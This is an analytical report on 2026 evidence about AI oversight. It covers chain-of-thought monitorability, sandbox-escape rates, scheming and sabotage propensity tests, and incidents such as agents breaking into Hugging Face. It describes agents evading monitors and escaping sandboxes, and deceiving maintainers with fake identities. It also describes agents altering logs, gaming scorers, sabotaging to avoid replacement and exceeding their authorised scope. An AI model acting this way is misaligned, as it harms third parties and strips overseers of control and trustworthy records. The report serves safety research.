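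The 45% covers only the runs in which Mythos 5.2 did not refuse. It refused in 64% of runs, so the figure over all runs is about 16%. Which percentage to use depends on whether refusals should count.

| Question | Figure |
|---|---|
| If the model tries to escape, how often does it succeed unnoticed? | 45% |
| If someone tells it to escape, how often does it succeed unnoticed? | 16% |
| How often would it escape unnoticed on its own initiative? | Not measured |

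The 45% is the better measure of the model's skill, and so of what it might do for someone who had overcome its reluctance. It is imperfect because the refused runs may have differed from the others. If Mythos 5.2 had attempted the escape in every run, its success rate could have been anywhere from 16% (if all the extra attempts had failed) to 80% (if they had all succeeded).

Refusals also complicate the comparison with earlier models. If an earlier model never refused and escaped unnoticed in 14% of its attempts, its rate over all runs would also be 14%, close to Mythos 5.2's 16%, even though Mythos 5.2 succeeded about three times as often when it tried. The rise from under 15% to 45% therefore shows that the newer model is more skilled, but an instruction to escape may be about as likely as before to lead to an unnoticed escape. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting,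 Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic found a lower tendency to escape in its own controlled tests. That is compatible with AISI's result, since a model can become less inclined to escape and better at it.

The 55% of attempts that failed include those in which the model never got out, so the monitor's catch rate is not simply 55%. If the model had broken out in 60 of 100 attempts and gone unnoticed in 45, the monitor would have caught a quarter of the escapes. If it had broken out in 90 and still gone unnoticed in 45, the monitor would have caught half. An overseer deciding whether to buy a better monitor or build a stronger sandbox would need to know how many attempts broke out.

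The monitor did much better against elaborate escapes, catching nearly every attempt when escape required the most complex operations. A stronger sandbox can therefore help the monitor as well as block the agent, because the agent has to take more steps, and more unusual ones, to get out.

### What OpenAI and Google report about their own models

OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra agrees with AISI's. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes the company as reporting "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". When researchers explicitly told Astra to evade monitoring, its monitorability fell further. OpenAI reports in the GPT-6.2 Astra system card, which Zvi quotes, that the newer model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that Gemini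 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, according to 凤凰网.

Developers have little reason to invent such findings about their own products, so their statements are somewhat credible. The statements can't be used to compare companies, because each company uses its own tests and monitors.

The same models often do better on other safety tests. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) observed when Astra was released that models might be getting both safer and harder to monitor. For example, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra triggered about half as many of the more serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol.

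A fall in flags is ambiguous when monitorability is falling too, because the number of correct flags is the number of misdeeds multiplied by the catch rate. If Sol misbehaved in 200 tasks and the monitor caught 90% of them, there would be 180 correct flags. If Astra then produced 90, it might have misbehaved in 100 tasks with the same catch rate, or in 200 with a catch rate of 45%. Better behaviour could well explain the drop, particularly if the monitor relied mostly on actions, but the number of flags isn't enough to establish that. OpenAI could distinguish the two explanations by planting known misdeeds among the tasks and measuring the share that the monitor flags for each model.

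### How the May 2026 forecast has fared

AISI had predicted a decline seven months before its December report. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on a literature review, original analysis, and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities. It concludes that oversight depends on features of today's AI systems that are likely to erode unless someone intervenes, and describes more than twenty ways this could happen. Most concern features that developers did not design to help overseers, such as models reasoning and storing memories in text that people can read.

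In Taylor's summary of the forecast, "likely" means a 55–75% chance that a problem reaches the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research and development. The forecast rated the chain of thought as the most informative source for monitors, but one under significant pressure. It described action monitoring as a minimum, adequate where harmful actions are plainly incriminating but insufficient by itself. It also predicted that models would increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour.

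The main prediction has held up so far. In December, Taylor and colleagues reported that many of the properties they tracked were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The clearest example is the rise from 6 to 40 minutes in the mathematics that models can do without writing it out. The sandbox results also fit the description of action monitoring as a floor, since the monitor did well against conspicuous operations but poorly where a model could escape using simpler ones.

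AISI's assessment of its own forecast deserves some caution, because four of the five people who wrote the forecast also worked on the December report. They chose both the predictions and the tests. The statements by OpenAI and Google DeepMind are therefore useful outside support, at least for the part about written reasoning.

Other parts of the forecast are unresolved. It covered systems that store their memories as lists of numbers instead of text, or that keep learning while in use, but neither AISI's December figures nor the developers' statements show whether such systems have begun to weaken oversight. According to the forecast, methods of reading a model's internal activity were also not mature enough to replace what overseers were losing. After testing Astra, OpenAI said it was investigating such methods, among others, so that it would not have to rely on visible reasoning alone,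 according to Financial Express. The forecast would be difficult to prove wrong because it applied only "absent effective intervention", so its defenders could credit the interventions if oversight held up.

OpenAI's researchers concluded in November that models will keep getting harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent, although they called unwritten reasoning and controllability "imperfect proxies". The proxies could mislead in either direction, because a model that can hide its reasoning may still write it out in full, and a model with little control over its reasoning may still leave out what a monitor needs. Direct tests of Astra's monitorability also point to a decline, which makes the case stronger than either proxy would alone.

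### Where monitoring still works

AISI still considers monitors useful where misbehaviour is hard to disguise or takes a lot of reasoning to carry out. A model's new abilities also help it least in these cases. It can solve a short problem without writing out its reasoning, but not yet a very long one, and it can keep a subject out of one page of reasoning much more easily than out of a hundred.

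In OpenAI's late 2026 tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, monitors that saw both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage and escape. Zvi accepts that result but expects chain-of-thought monitoring to soon have little value in the cases that matter most. In another result from late 2026, some of OpenAI's agents tried to alter records of their own runs, but their reasoning remained transparent while they did so, and METR found no evidence that any had successfully tampered with the reasoning itself.

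Overseers can also improve the monitor or make the model easier to follow. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a weak monitor followed a strong agent better when it had more computing time, and that the extra time helped more if the monitor could read the agent's reasoning. The monitor also did better when researchers asked the agent follow-up questions and showed it the reasoning behind the answers. A company can replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model can be just as capable and is easier to monitor, but it needs more computation overall, and competition may make companies reluctant to pay for that.

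Using several monitors helps most if they miss different things. Suppose one monitor reads actions and misses 45% of escapes, while another reads reasoning and misses 30%. If their misses are independent, the pair misses only 13.5% of escapes. If every escape that gets past the reasoning monitor also gets past the action monitor, the pair still misses 30%. Taylor recommends research into which methods tend to fail together. Reasoning and action monitors probably do to some extent, because a short, simple misdeed leaves little evidence for either to detect.

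A company also has to repeat its measurements whenever it changes the model. Help Net Security notes that a new model behaves differently as soon as it goes live, but the monitor's rules are still based on the old model's behavior until someone updates them. OpenAI's monitor covers about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but it could still have a low catch rate if the company tuned it to a model that wrote down more of its thinking.

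## Simulations of whether models act covertly without being told to

The amount of misconduct a monitor misses depends on both its catch rate and how often agents misbehave. A monitor that misses half of all sabotage attempts lets few through if agents make only one attempt in ten million sessions. Capability tests can't measure how often agents misbehave, so researchers need separate experiments to measure this propensity.

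A model that can hide a side task expertly but never attempts one is safe only until someone instructs it to or further training changes its behavior, and its developer would see no sign of the danger in its clean record. A model that keeps attempting side tasks and getting caught gives its developer evidence to act on. But if the developer doesn't retrain or withdraw it, it becomes more dangerous as it gets better at hiding them.

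### How testers leave out the instruction

In a propensity test, testers give an agent a realistic job and a motive or opportunity for misconduct, then record what it does. In the stationery example, they would drop the instruction to sneak in green pens. The assistant would still compile the weekly order, but its files would include a manager's note saying that the office will replace the assistant if spending goes over budget this month. The assistant would also be able to edit the spending record, and the testers would watch whether it changed the figures.

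They can repeat the test with prompts that push the assistant harder.

| Prompt | What the testers tell the assistant | What misconduct would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Compile the order | The model misbehaves as it stands |
| Encouragement | Compile the order, think about your own situation and pursue your goals | General talk of ambition is enough to set it off |
| Hidden goal | Compile the order, but what matters most to you is that the office uses green pens | The model will act covertly for a goal that someone gives it |

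Only the neutral prompt tests the model roughly as customers use it. The hidden-goal prompt tests whether the model would deceive people to pursue a goal its developer didn't intend, if training left it with one. This prompt differs from a stealth test because the testers don't tell the model to deceive anyone.

In Apollo Research's study of December 2024, the subject of Meinke's talk, researchers gave models a goal, usually told them to pursue it at all costs, and let them discover that their developers wanted something else. Several models then deceived their developers or tried to evade oversight, and a few occasionally did so without being told to pursue the goal at all costs. The study showed that models could scheme when circumstances pushed them towards it, but it did not measure how often they would do so in ordinary work.

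*SchemeArena* (2026) uses one set of scenarios to test separately when agents scheme voluntarily and what they can carry out when given guidance. It also compares agents' written reasoning with their actions, since either can show scheming without the other. GPT-4o generates the output of every tool for all the models tested, which makes the comparison between them fairer, but the simulation is only as convincing as GPT-4o can make it. The models tested, such as o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also old, so the study is more useful for its method than for estimating how often current models scheme.

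### Google DeepMind's simulated workplaces

Google DeepMind ran two kinds of propensity test on its Gemini models in 2026. *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) describes the broader one, which uses 17 scenarios where an agent doing coding or research has some incentive to sabotage its work. Another language model, the auditor, reads a short description of each scenario and simulates everything around the agent, including the users and the tools.

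Gram builds on *Petri* (2025), which Anthropic developed and first ran on 14 models with 111 starting instructions. Petri's scenarios cover deception, whistleblowing and cooperation with human misuse, so an overall rate of misbehaviour is hard to interpret. Gram's scenarios cover only sabotage. In some, a misaligned agent could use sabotage to protect itself or gain power. In others, sabotage would help the agent finish a legitimate task, but in a way the user would not want.

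Google DeepMind also changed how the auditor behaves. Petri's auditor pushes the agent towards misconduct and sometimes writes the start of the agent's answer, including misaligned reasoning. If the agent continues that answer, this is weak evidence of its own tendencies. Gram therefore has both a neutral auditor, which simulates the workplace and watches, and a red-teaming auditor, which pushes the agent towards misconduct. Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of the simulations, and in up to 8% with the red-teaming auditor.

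An average over 17 scenarios doesn't show how misbehaviour is spread across them. A rate of 2.5% could mean that the agent misbehaves 2.5% of the time in every scenario, or 42.5% of the time in one and never in the other 16. The first pattern would suggest general unreliability, and the second a specific fault that engineers might find and fix. One of the Google DeepMind researchers has warned against reducing such behaviour to a few numbers, because the result depends heavily on which scenarios the testers chose.

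After reading the transcripts, the researchers attributed much of the misconduct to two behaviors, which they group under "overeagerness". Sometimes Gemini treated a fictional-looking scenario as a story and played the misaligned AI it seemed to call for. At other times it pursued its assigned goal so hard that it ignored the user's unstated limits. The second behavior appeared stronger in more capable models. Gemini 3 models also produced notably more scheming-related reasoning than Gemini 2.5 models. One of the researchers said that unpublished evidence ruled out capability as the only cause of that increase.

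Google DeepMind built an investigator agent to find out what triggers a particular failure. It reconstructs the scenario in a fixed form, confirms that the misbehaviour recurs, and then removes one element at a time. In one scenario, Gemini was summarising a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing Gemini, and it sabotaged the work in 6.2% of runs. The rate fell to 0.2% when a sentence about wiping the model's weights was removed. Removing language that called Gemini powerful and placed it in a sandbox reduced sabotage further.

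The first of these results could mean either that Gemini was playing a part and took the threat as a cue, or that it was trying to protect itself. A model that really wanted to survive would also behave well once nobody threatened it. The second result is better evidence of role-play, because calling an agent powerful gives it no new reason to commit sabotage. Lindner and colleagues found more generally that making the environments more realistic and removing nudges tended to bring sabotage close to zero.

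### Real code and an opportunity to weaken oversight

Google DeepMind's other tests were honeypots, named after the systems that computer security defenders set up to attract and study intruders. The researchers gave Gemini coding tasks in the company's own alignment research code. The opportunity to misbehave came from the task itself rather than from planted flaws. For instance, in some tasks the code belonged to a monitor that watches models like Gemini, and only a scheming agent would have a reason to weaken it.

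In some tests the model reviewed a series of changes and proposed improvements, and in others it worked as a coding agent with ordinary developer tools. The tests ran in isolated copies, so no sabotage could reach the company's products or model training. The researchers tested Gemini 3.0 Flash, 3.0 Pro Preview and 3.1 Pro Preview with prompts that covered the whole scale.

| Prompt | Result |
|---|---|
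| No added prompt | No scheming by any of the three models |
| Encouragement, in ten versions | Scheming was rare, and occurred only with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and two of the ten versions |
| Hidden goal, such as legal personhood for language models | Some models schemed, with large differences between them |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview needed less nudging than the others and was more willing to play a role and take risks. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview often ignored the goal it was given. The two versions of the encouragement that worked were ones the researchers had optimised to make the model think about its own situation, so they are not typical of what customers write. But customers write a very large number of prompts, and a test of ten versions can't show how many of those prompts would have a similar effect.

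A test that never detects scheming might be too insensitive to do so. To check this, the researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both a hidden goal and encouragement. In every honeypot, the model then schemed more often than in the baseline settings, so the tests can detect at least this artificially induced scheming. Across the models and prompts, scheming was most common when the code belonged to a monitor for models like the one being tested. This is some evidence that the models were responding to the opportunity rather than misbehaving at random.

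Models rarely suspected that the honeypots were tests, as one would expect from work on real code. The added prompts caused most of the suspicion that did arise. This measure includes only suspicion that models mentioned without being asked. The researchers did not ask models to tell honeypot transcripts from real ones, which they expected would have produced a higher figure.

Google DeepMind argues that a model that takes a planted opportunity to misbehave, without being prompted to, would provide strong evidence of misalignment. Not taking the opportunity is weaker evidence of good intentions. If a misaligned model sabotaged 1% of such tasks at random, 500 runs would have a more than 99% chance of exposing it. But a model waiting for a more valuable opportunity might sabotage none of the 500. This is the deferred subversion that Meinke describes, and because of it, low rates of covert action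 in simulations can't settle whether a capable model is scheming.

### Gemini 3 Pro's deception in outside tests

Before Gemini 3 Pro's release in November 2025, outside testers found some strategic deception by the model in limited circumstances. Google DeepMind replied that the model lacks the stealth to do severe harm.

The reply depends on the model being bad at deceiving people, even if it may sometimes try. That is a legitimate use of an inability argument, but it means the company has to rely on its stealth challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro passed one in four of them. The company also has to make the argument again for each new model. If a successor were just as inclined to deceive but good at hiding it, the reply would no longer apply, even though the successor's propensity score would look no worse.

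The honeypot results for Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview are compatible with the outside testers' findings because the two groups tested different situations. A model can behave well on coding tasks and still deceive someone elsewhere.

### Unrequested attacks by GPT-6 Astra

On 28 September 2026, AISI published a test in which a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, while trying to complete its assignment, carried out supply-chain attacks that nobody had requested. A supply-chain attack puts harmful code into software that other people trust and install. The simulation contained no live systems, and the classifiers that normally block such activity were off.

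Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the model proposed an attack on targets outside the test after receiving a summary of earlier, failed attempts at its security task. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Even when AISI's instructions explicitly limited the test to certain local systems, Astra occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

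Astra created fake identities to deceive the simulated developers who maintained the software, and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. Without this deception, the developers would have had good reason to reject the code, so the attack depended on stealth, as sabotage does.

Astra was often quite open with the people running the test, however. It frequently asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Punto Informatico adds that Astra justified its actions by saying that the attack was not dangerous or that nobody had forbidden it. An overseer who read the requests would have learned of the plan in time to refuse, but the developers targeted by the attack would not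 have learned of it in time.

The rise from 6.3% to 29.2% could reflect greater propensity, greater capability or both, because a model must attempt an attack and succeed to complete one. Suppose Sol had attempted attacks in 30% of runs and succeeded in 21% of those, while Astra had attempted them in 40% and succeeded in 73%. These invented figures would produce both results, with most of the increase coming from skill. AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity, including incomplete attacks, at a higher rate than the older models. Greater readiness to attack therefore probably explains some of the increase, though more capable models may also get further before they give up.

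### Two tests that rank the same models in opposite orders

OpenAI's own test of whether a model stays within its authorised scope gave nearly the opposite result. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI designed the test after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which its agents broke out of an evaluation and into another company's systems. The test measures whether a model goes beyond its target when given a difficult or impossible task.

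| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: the model goes beyond its authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| AISI: the model completes an attack on out-of-scope targets | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Both results can be correct, because the tests count different acts and put the models in different positions. Astra's training may also have taught it to avoid the kind of overreach OpenAI had learned to look for, but not removed its underlying readiness to overreach. Seeing no failures doesn't rule out rare ones, either. A model that misbehaves in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of showing no misbehavior in 300 runs.

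OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra was much less likely than Sol to take destructive actions or circumvent controls in realistic browsing and office work. Socket, a software security company, objects in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's launch announcement left out contrary independent findings. OpenAI did include outside tests in its system card, and in some of them Astra attempted similar attacks.

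A blog post, *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, goes further and rejects any general claim about alignment, by OpenAI or Anthropic, that rests on rates of misbehavior in mundane tasks. This is too strong if it means that such rates are worthless, because a customer who uses Astra for office work has good reason to care about them. But a model would rarely gain much by misbehaving in routine tasks, so a low rate there is compatible with a high rate in the unusual situations that matter most to the argument about severe harm.

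### From a simulated rate to a real one

Forecasting from a simulated rate requires knowing how often each situation arises in real use. In an invented example, an agent commits sabotage in 6% of sessions in which it reads about its own replacement, and in 0.1% of sessions in which it can't finish its task without crossing an unstated limit. A test with equal numbers of both would give a rate of about 3%, and talk of replacement would look like the main problem. But if the first situation arises in one real session in 100,000 and the second in one in 20, a million sessions would produce about 50 acts of sabotage involving unstated limits and probably one or none involving replacement.

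Testers don't sample situations in proportion to how often they occur, because searching for failures directly is an efficient way to discover which ones are possible. Anthropic (2026) describes its simulations of models from six developers as an effort in which researchers "actively look for substantial agentic misalignment". The share of such searches that find a failure therefore doesn't measure how often models fail in ordinary use.

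AISI's 29.2% is conditional in a similar way. It applies to a model that has a security task, has read about failed attempts at it, and has no classifiers to block it. AISI had reason to examine this situation because agents had taken unsanctioned action in its earlier cyber tests, which covered seven models and 122 runs. The institute considers information from past incidents valuable for predicting where models may fail, but acknowledges that it doesn't help find failures no earlier model has shown, so simulated rates can be too low as well as too high.

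AISI concluded from its transcripts and from earlier incidents that it was "possible the model could attempt this unsanctioned behaviour" outside a simulation. It said the main limitation of its results was the model's awareness of the simulation. The test shows that Astra will deceive strangers to complete a task under some conditions, and customers or developers who know those conditions can avoid them or add safeguards. OpenAI's standard safeguards should block the behaviour, but AISI thought sandboxes and monitoring might also be necessary.

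### Scheming, overzealousness or role-play

Researchers disagree about how to classify such behaviour. Astra's conduct in AISI's simulation is better described as overzealous task completion, with deception as one of the means, than as scheming in Meinke's sense. Astra was pursuing the goal the testers had set, and it asked their permission, which a model trying to escape their control would be unlikely to do.

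Gemini's record is more mixed. Google DeepMind concludes that its current models do not appear to be coherently misaligned, but that people can prompt them into sophisticated scheming and that their overeagerness creates real risks when they work autonomously. Its evidence that the sabotage was role-play is fairly good, because the sabotage nearly disappeared once the scenarios were more realistic and no longer contained hints of misconduct, as we would expect if the models had been acting out a story.

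Claude Mythos 5 attacked no less often after AISI told it that its target was a real person, which by the same reasoning counts against role-play as the explanation. The two companies' models may therefore misbehave for different reasons, so an explanation that holds for Gemini isn't grounds for being less concerned about Claude or Astra.

Even if a model is only playing a part, the people affected may not be much safer, because an agent with real tools can do real damage whether or not it believes the scenario is real. One Google DeepMind researcher argued that a model whose behaviour depends too heavily on trigger phrases is in effect misaligned, because people will never manage to avoid all such phrases. He was also unsure how much a willingness to play a misaligned character differs from being very close to misalignment. Developers routinely tell their agents that they are powerful and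 autonomous, so some of the phrases that triggered Gemini could easily appear in an ordinary product.

The explanations matter more for deciding what to do about the behaviour. Clearer limits and better training on when to stop should help with an overzealous model, and cleaner prompts should help with one that plays along. Neither approach would do much about a scheming model, which would learn what its developers were looking for and wait. An overseer should also expect different amounts of stealth under each explanation. A scheming model hides mainly from its developer, whereas Astra mostly hid from outsiders and told its supposed supervisor what it planned to do. A person who read that message could have stopped the attack by refusing, if Astra had respected the refusal, but in the simulation only a machine replied.

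## What the unauthorised actions of AI agents in 2026 showed about detection

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents took unauthorised actions on real systems, where people could notice and step in. Most of these incidents began as tests of what the agents could do, but they also give some evidence of how well real oversight works.

| Incident | Date of action | Who noticed, and when | Disclosure | Reported concealment |
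|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems | From April | Anthropic, after 21 July | 30 July | – |
| Google's Gemini, during a test | May | – | Confirmed in September | – |
| OpenAI and a Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, in August | 10 September, to the US government | – |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Misleading descriptions, attempts to alter records |
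| Agents in AISI's tests target real people | 25–28 July | AISI, 28 July | By August | Fake identities, edited activity |

A dash marks a missing detail.

Detection and response times varied widely. AISI noticed within three days of the first action, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, shut the intruders out on the third day of the break-in. OpenAI traced that break-in to its own agents nine days after it began. Anthropic took at least 82 days to start looking for its earliest incidents. In the Medicare case, OpenAI reported the access to the government 84 days after it happened.

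A long delay before detection is evidence of stealth only if the agent hid well. It can also mean that nobody looked, or that somebody saw a sign and did nothing about it.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to exploit a weakness in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It intended the agents to have no internet access and no contact with one another.

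According to OpenAI's technical report, there had been signs weeks earlier that neither barrier was working. Around 26 May an internal team saw unauthorised internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. On 27 June a security tool flagged scanning of the internal network. The responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using a shared software service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

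By then agents had gained administrator rights over the service. They generated so much traffic that the service crashed on 4 July, and responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs of a takeover. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the weakness and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Agents were back on the internet the next day and soon found another weakness to exploit.

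Agents that crash the service they depend on are not being stealthy. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes a failure to see some warnings and to act on others. The earlier calculation assumed that people stop the agent whenever they notice an action. If they notice 1% of actions but respond to only a tenth of those, each action has a 0.1% chance of getting the agent stopped. Without the agent becoming any better at hiding, its chance of completing 300 actions then rises from about 5% to about 74%.

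Hugging Face detected the intrusion without OpenAI's help. It reported the attack to the police and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data.

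OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July because they had also attacked a second target, OpenAI's own internal systems. That attack led to an alert on 19 July, and responders investigating it found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in. Its investigators had also found the address of an OpenAI server, which might eventually have led the two companies to the same connection.

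The agents' speed was a problem even where detection worked. They took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face responded much faster than Mandiant's median of ten days, but the agents had already taken credentials and copied private code.

On 19 July, OpenAI's responders were also slower than its agents. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and they began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and passwords, and took control of a machine that the shared service ran on. Better hiding would have made little difference to how far the agents got that afternoon, because of this delay.

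### What the agents were after, and from whom they hid

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, examine about 1,300 transcripts and the message board. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

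The agents were trying to pass their test. Many had impossible tasks, because the weakness they were told to use could not produce the required result. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). These made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating, so they did not simply submit the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 mentioned the scorer among their reasons, according to an AI classification that the investigators had no time to check carefully.

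The agents put great effort into hiding from a scorer that would read their transcripts, and much less into hiding from the people who could have stopped them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had no such scorer, and the agents could have passed by submitting their answers.

The agents also divided up the work, with one assigning tasks to hundreds of others. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the group, and late in the incident a few began signing their messages so that others could verify who had sent them. Barrett and colleagues had warned that copies of a model might achieve together what no single copy could, and the investigators believe this happened here.

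OpenAI reports that the models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs, while Wijk and colleagues found that the agents did not seem interested in manipulating their chain of thought. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. But Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their set, in which an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. All were small, obvious tests, including one whose output was the word "SPOOFTEST". Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's monitors use separate records. Even so, an overseer can't treat a transcript as reliable evidence if the agent has taken control of the system that produces it.

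The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks at both companies, but rarely about deceiving people. The clearest examples of deceiving people were the bland descriptions that agents attached to malicious files and code changes at Hugging Face. This finding is somewhat uncertain because the investigators could not read so many long transcripts themselves. They left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. Even with good records, the analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing credits over six days.

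### An agent that hid from people

The clearest attempt to deceive people occurred in tests by AISI, whose *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake people to persuade the maintainer to approve it. When somebody publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

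The deception did not persuade the maintainer, who refused the code. It also seems to have done little to delay detection by AISI, whose security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving through a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The agent had used this network to get round a website's restrictions. Hiding from one overseer can therefore make an agent easier for another to notice.

AISI's staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They then searched the other runs and found the rest of the 19 actions. One agent's careless step thus exposed other agents' actions, which matches the assumption in the earlier calculation about copies.

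AISI still found out up to three days late. The alert came from general security monitoring, as AISI was not monitoring the tests live. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that decision quickly enough. The agent's concealment might have delayed outsiders for longer if they had been less careful, but the lack of live monitoring better explains AISI's own delay.

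### Incidents that nobody was looking for

Anthropic began searching its records only after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the search covered 141,006 runs, of which six were affected, or about one in 23,500.

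Anthropic's transcripts had contained evidence of the incidents since the spring. Almost all of the delay on Anthropic's side came from not looking, since the company found and published the incidents within nine days of deciding to look.

State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions. The agents may have hidden their activity, or the organisations' security may have been weak. The missed intrusions are poor evidence of the agents' skill unless we know how closely the organisations were monitoring their systems.

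The Medicare case involves two delays. OpenAI learned in August of an access that had happened on 18 June, 44 to 74 days earlier. It told the government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days after learning of it. An agent's stealth could explain part of the first delay but none of the second. It is impossible to tell from the dates alone whether the agent hid or nobody checked. The same is true of the Gemini test, which was confirmed about four months after the event.

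### Agents under the checks designed for employees

Google DeepMind's case for requiring exceptional stealth depends on default oversight working about as well on AI as on employees. The incidents give this some support. A code reviewer stopped the malicious change, AISI's network monitoring caught its agent, and Hugging Face detected its intruders. OpenAI's security tools raised alerts in June and July. Most of these are ordinary precautions that long predate AI agents.

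Such checks work on employees partly because people recognise misconduct. An employee who scanned the company's network and created a secret administrator account would probably have to explain it that day. But overseers expect an agent in a hacking test to look for weaknesses, so they can easily explain away an alert about the same behaviour. This may be why the staff on call let the run continue in June.

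Employers also leave many rules unstated because their staff know the law and have something to lose by breaking it. AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people online. The need for clearer instructions "was not clear in advance", according to AISI's technical report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The models seemed at one point to recognise that they were dealing with the real GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but did not infer that they should stop.

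Companies also rely on colleagues for oversight, since an employee who plans something dishonest has to worry that a co-worker will report it. The investigators found only three to six agents at OpenAI that considered alerting a person, and none did. Some took the others' participation as a reason to join in. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

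The larger problem was that much of the oversight was missing. Before the incident, OpenAI had concentrated its chain-of-thought monitoring on internal coding work and paid less attention to the research systems where the attack began. AISI had no live monitor on its tests, and Anthropic did not look for break-ins among its runs until July. These cases therefore did not fully test the assumption that default oversight works on AI.

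A safety argument that rests on a model's lack of stealth assumes that somebody is watching the model. The June alert showed that it must also assume people will act on what they notice. The argument could still hold inside a company that reviews its agents' work closely. The incidents are weak evidence about that case because they involved intrusions during tests, while the argument about sabotage concerns damaged work that people later trust.

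### How much comfort to take from the limited harm

Developers can fairly reply that the damage was small and that people eventually traced it. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. In one episode, its agents replaced a trusted file in an internal store with their own version, which could have led to real sabotage, but the company found no evidence that anything had used the file. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's account of the attack, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). None of these incidents caused anything close to severe harm as Barrett and colleagues define it, so they do not refute the claim that severe harm requires stealth.

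But good oversight was only part of the reason. The agents at Hugging Face had administrator-level access for roughly a day before the company shut them out, long enough to delete or corrupt a great deal. They mostly used that access to look for clues about a scorer. One agent refrained from restarting or deleting machines because of what it called "huge ethical risks". An agent with a destructive goal and the same access might have done irreversible damage before anyone responded.

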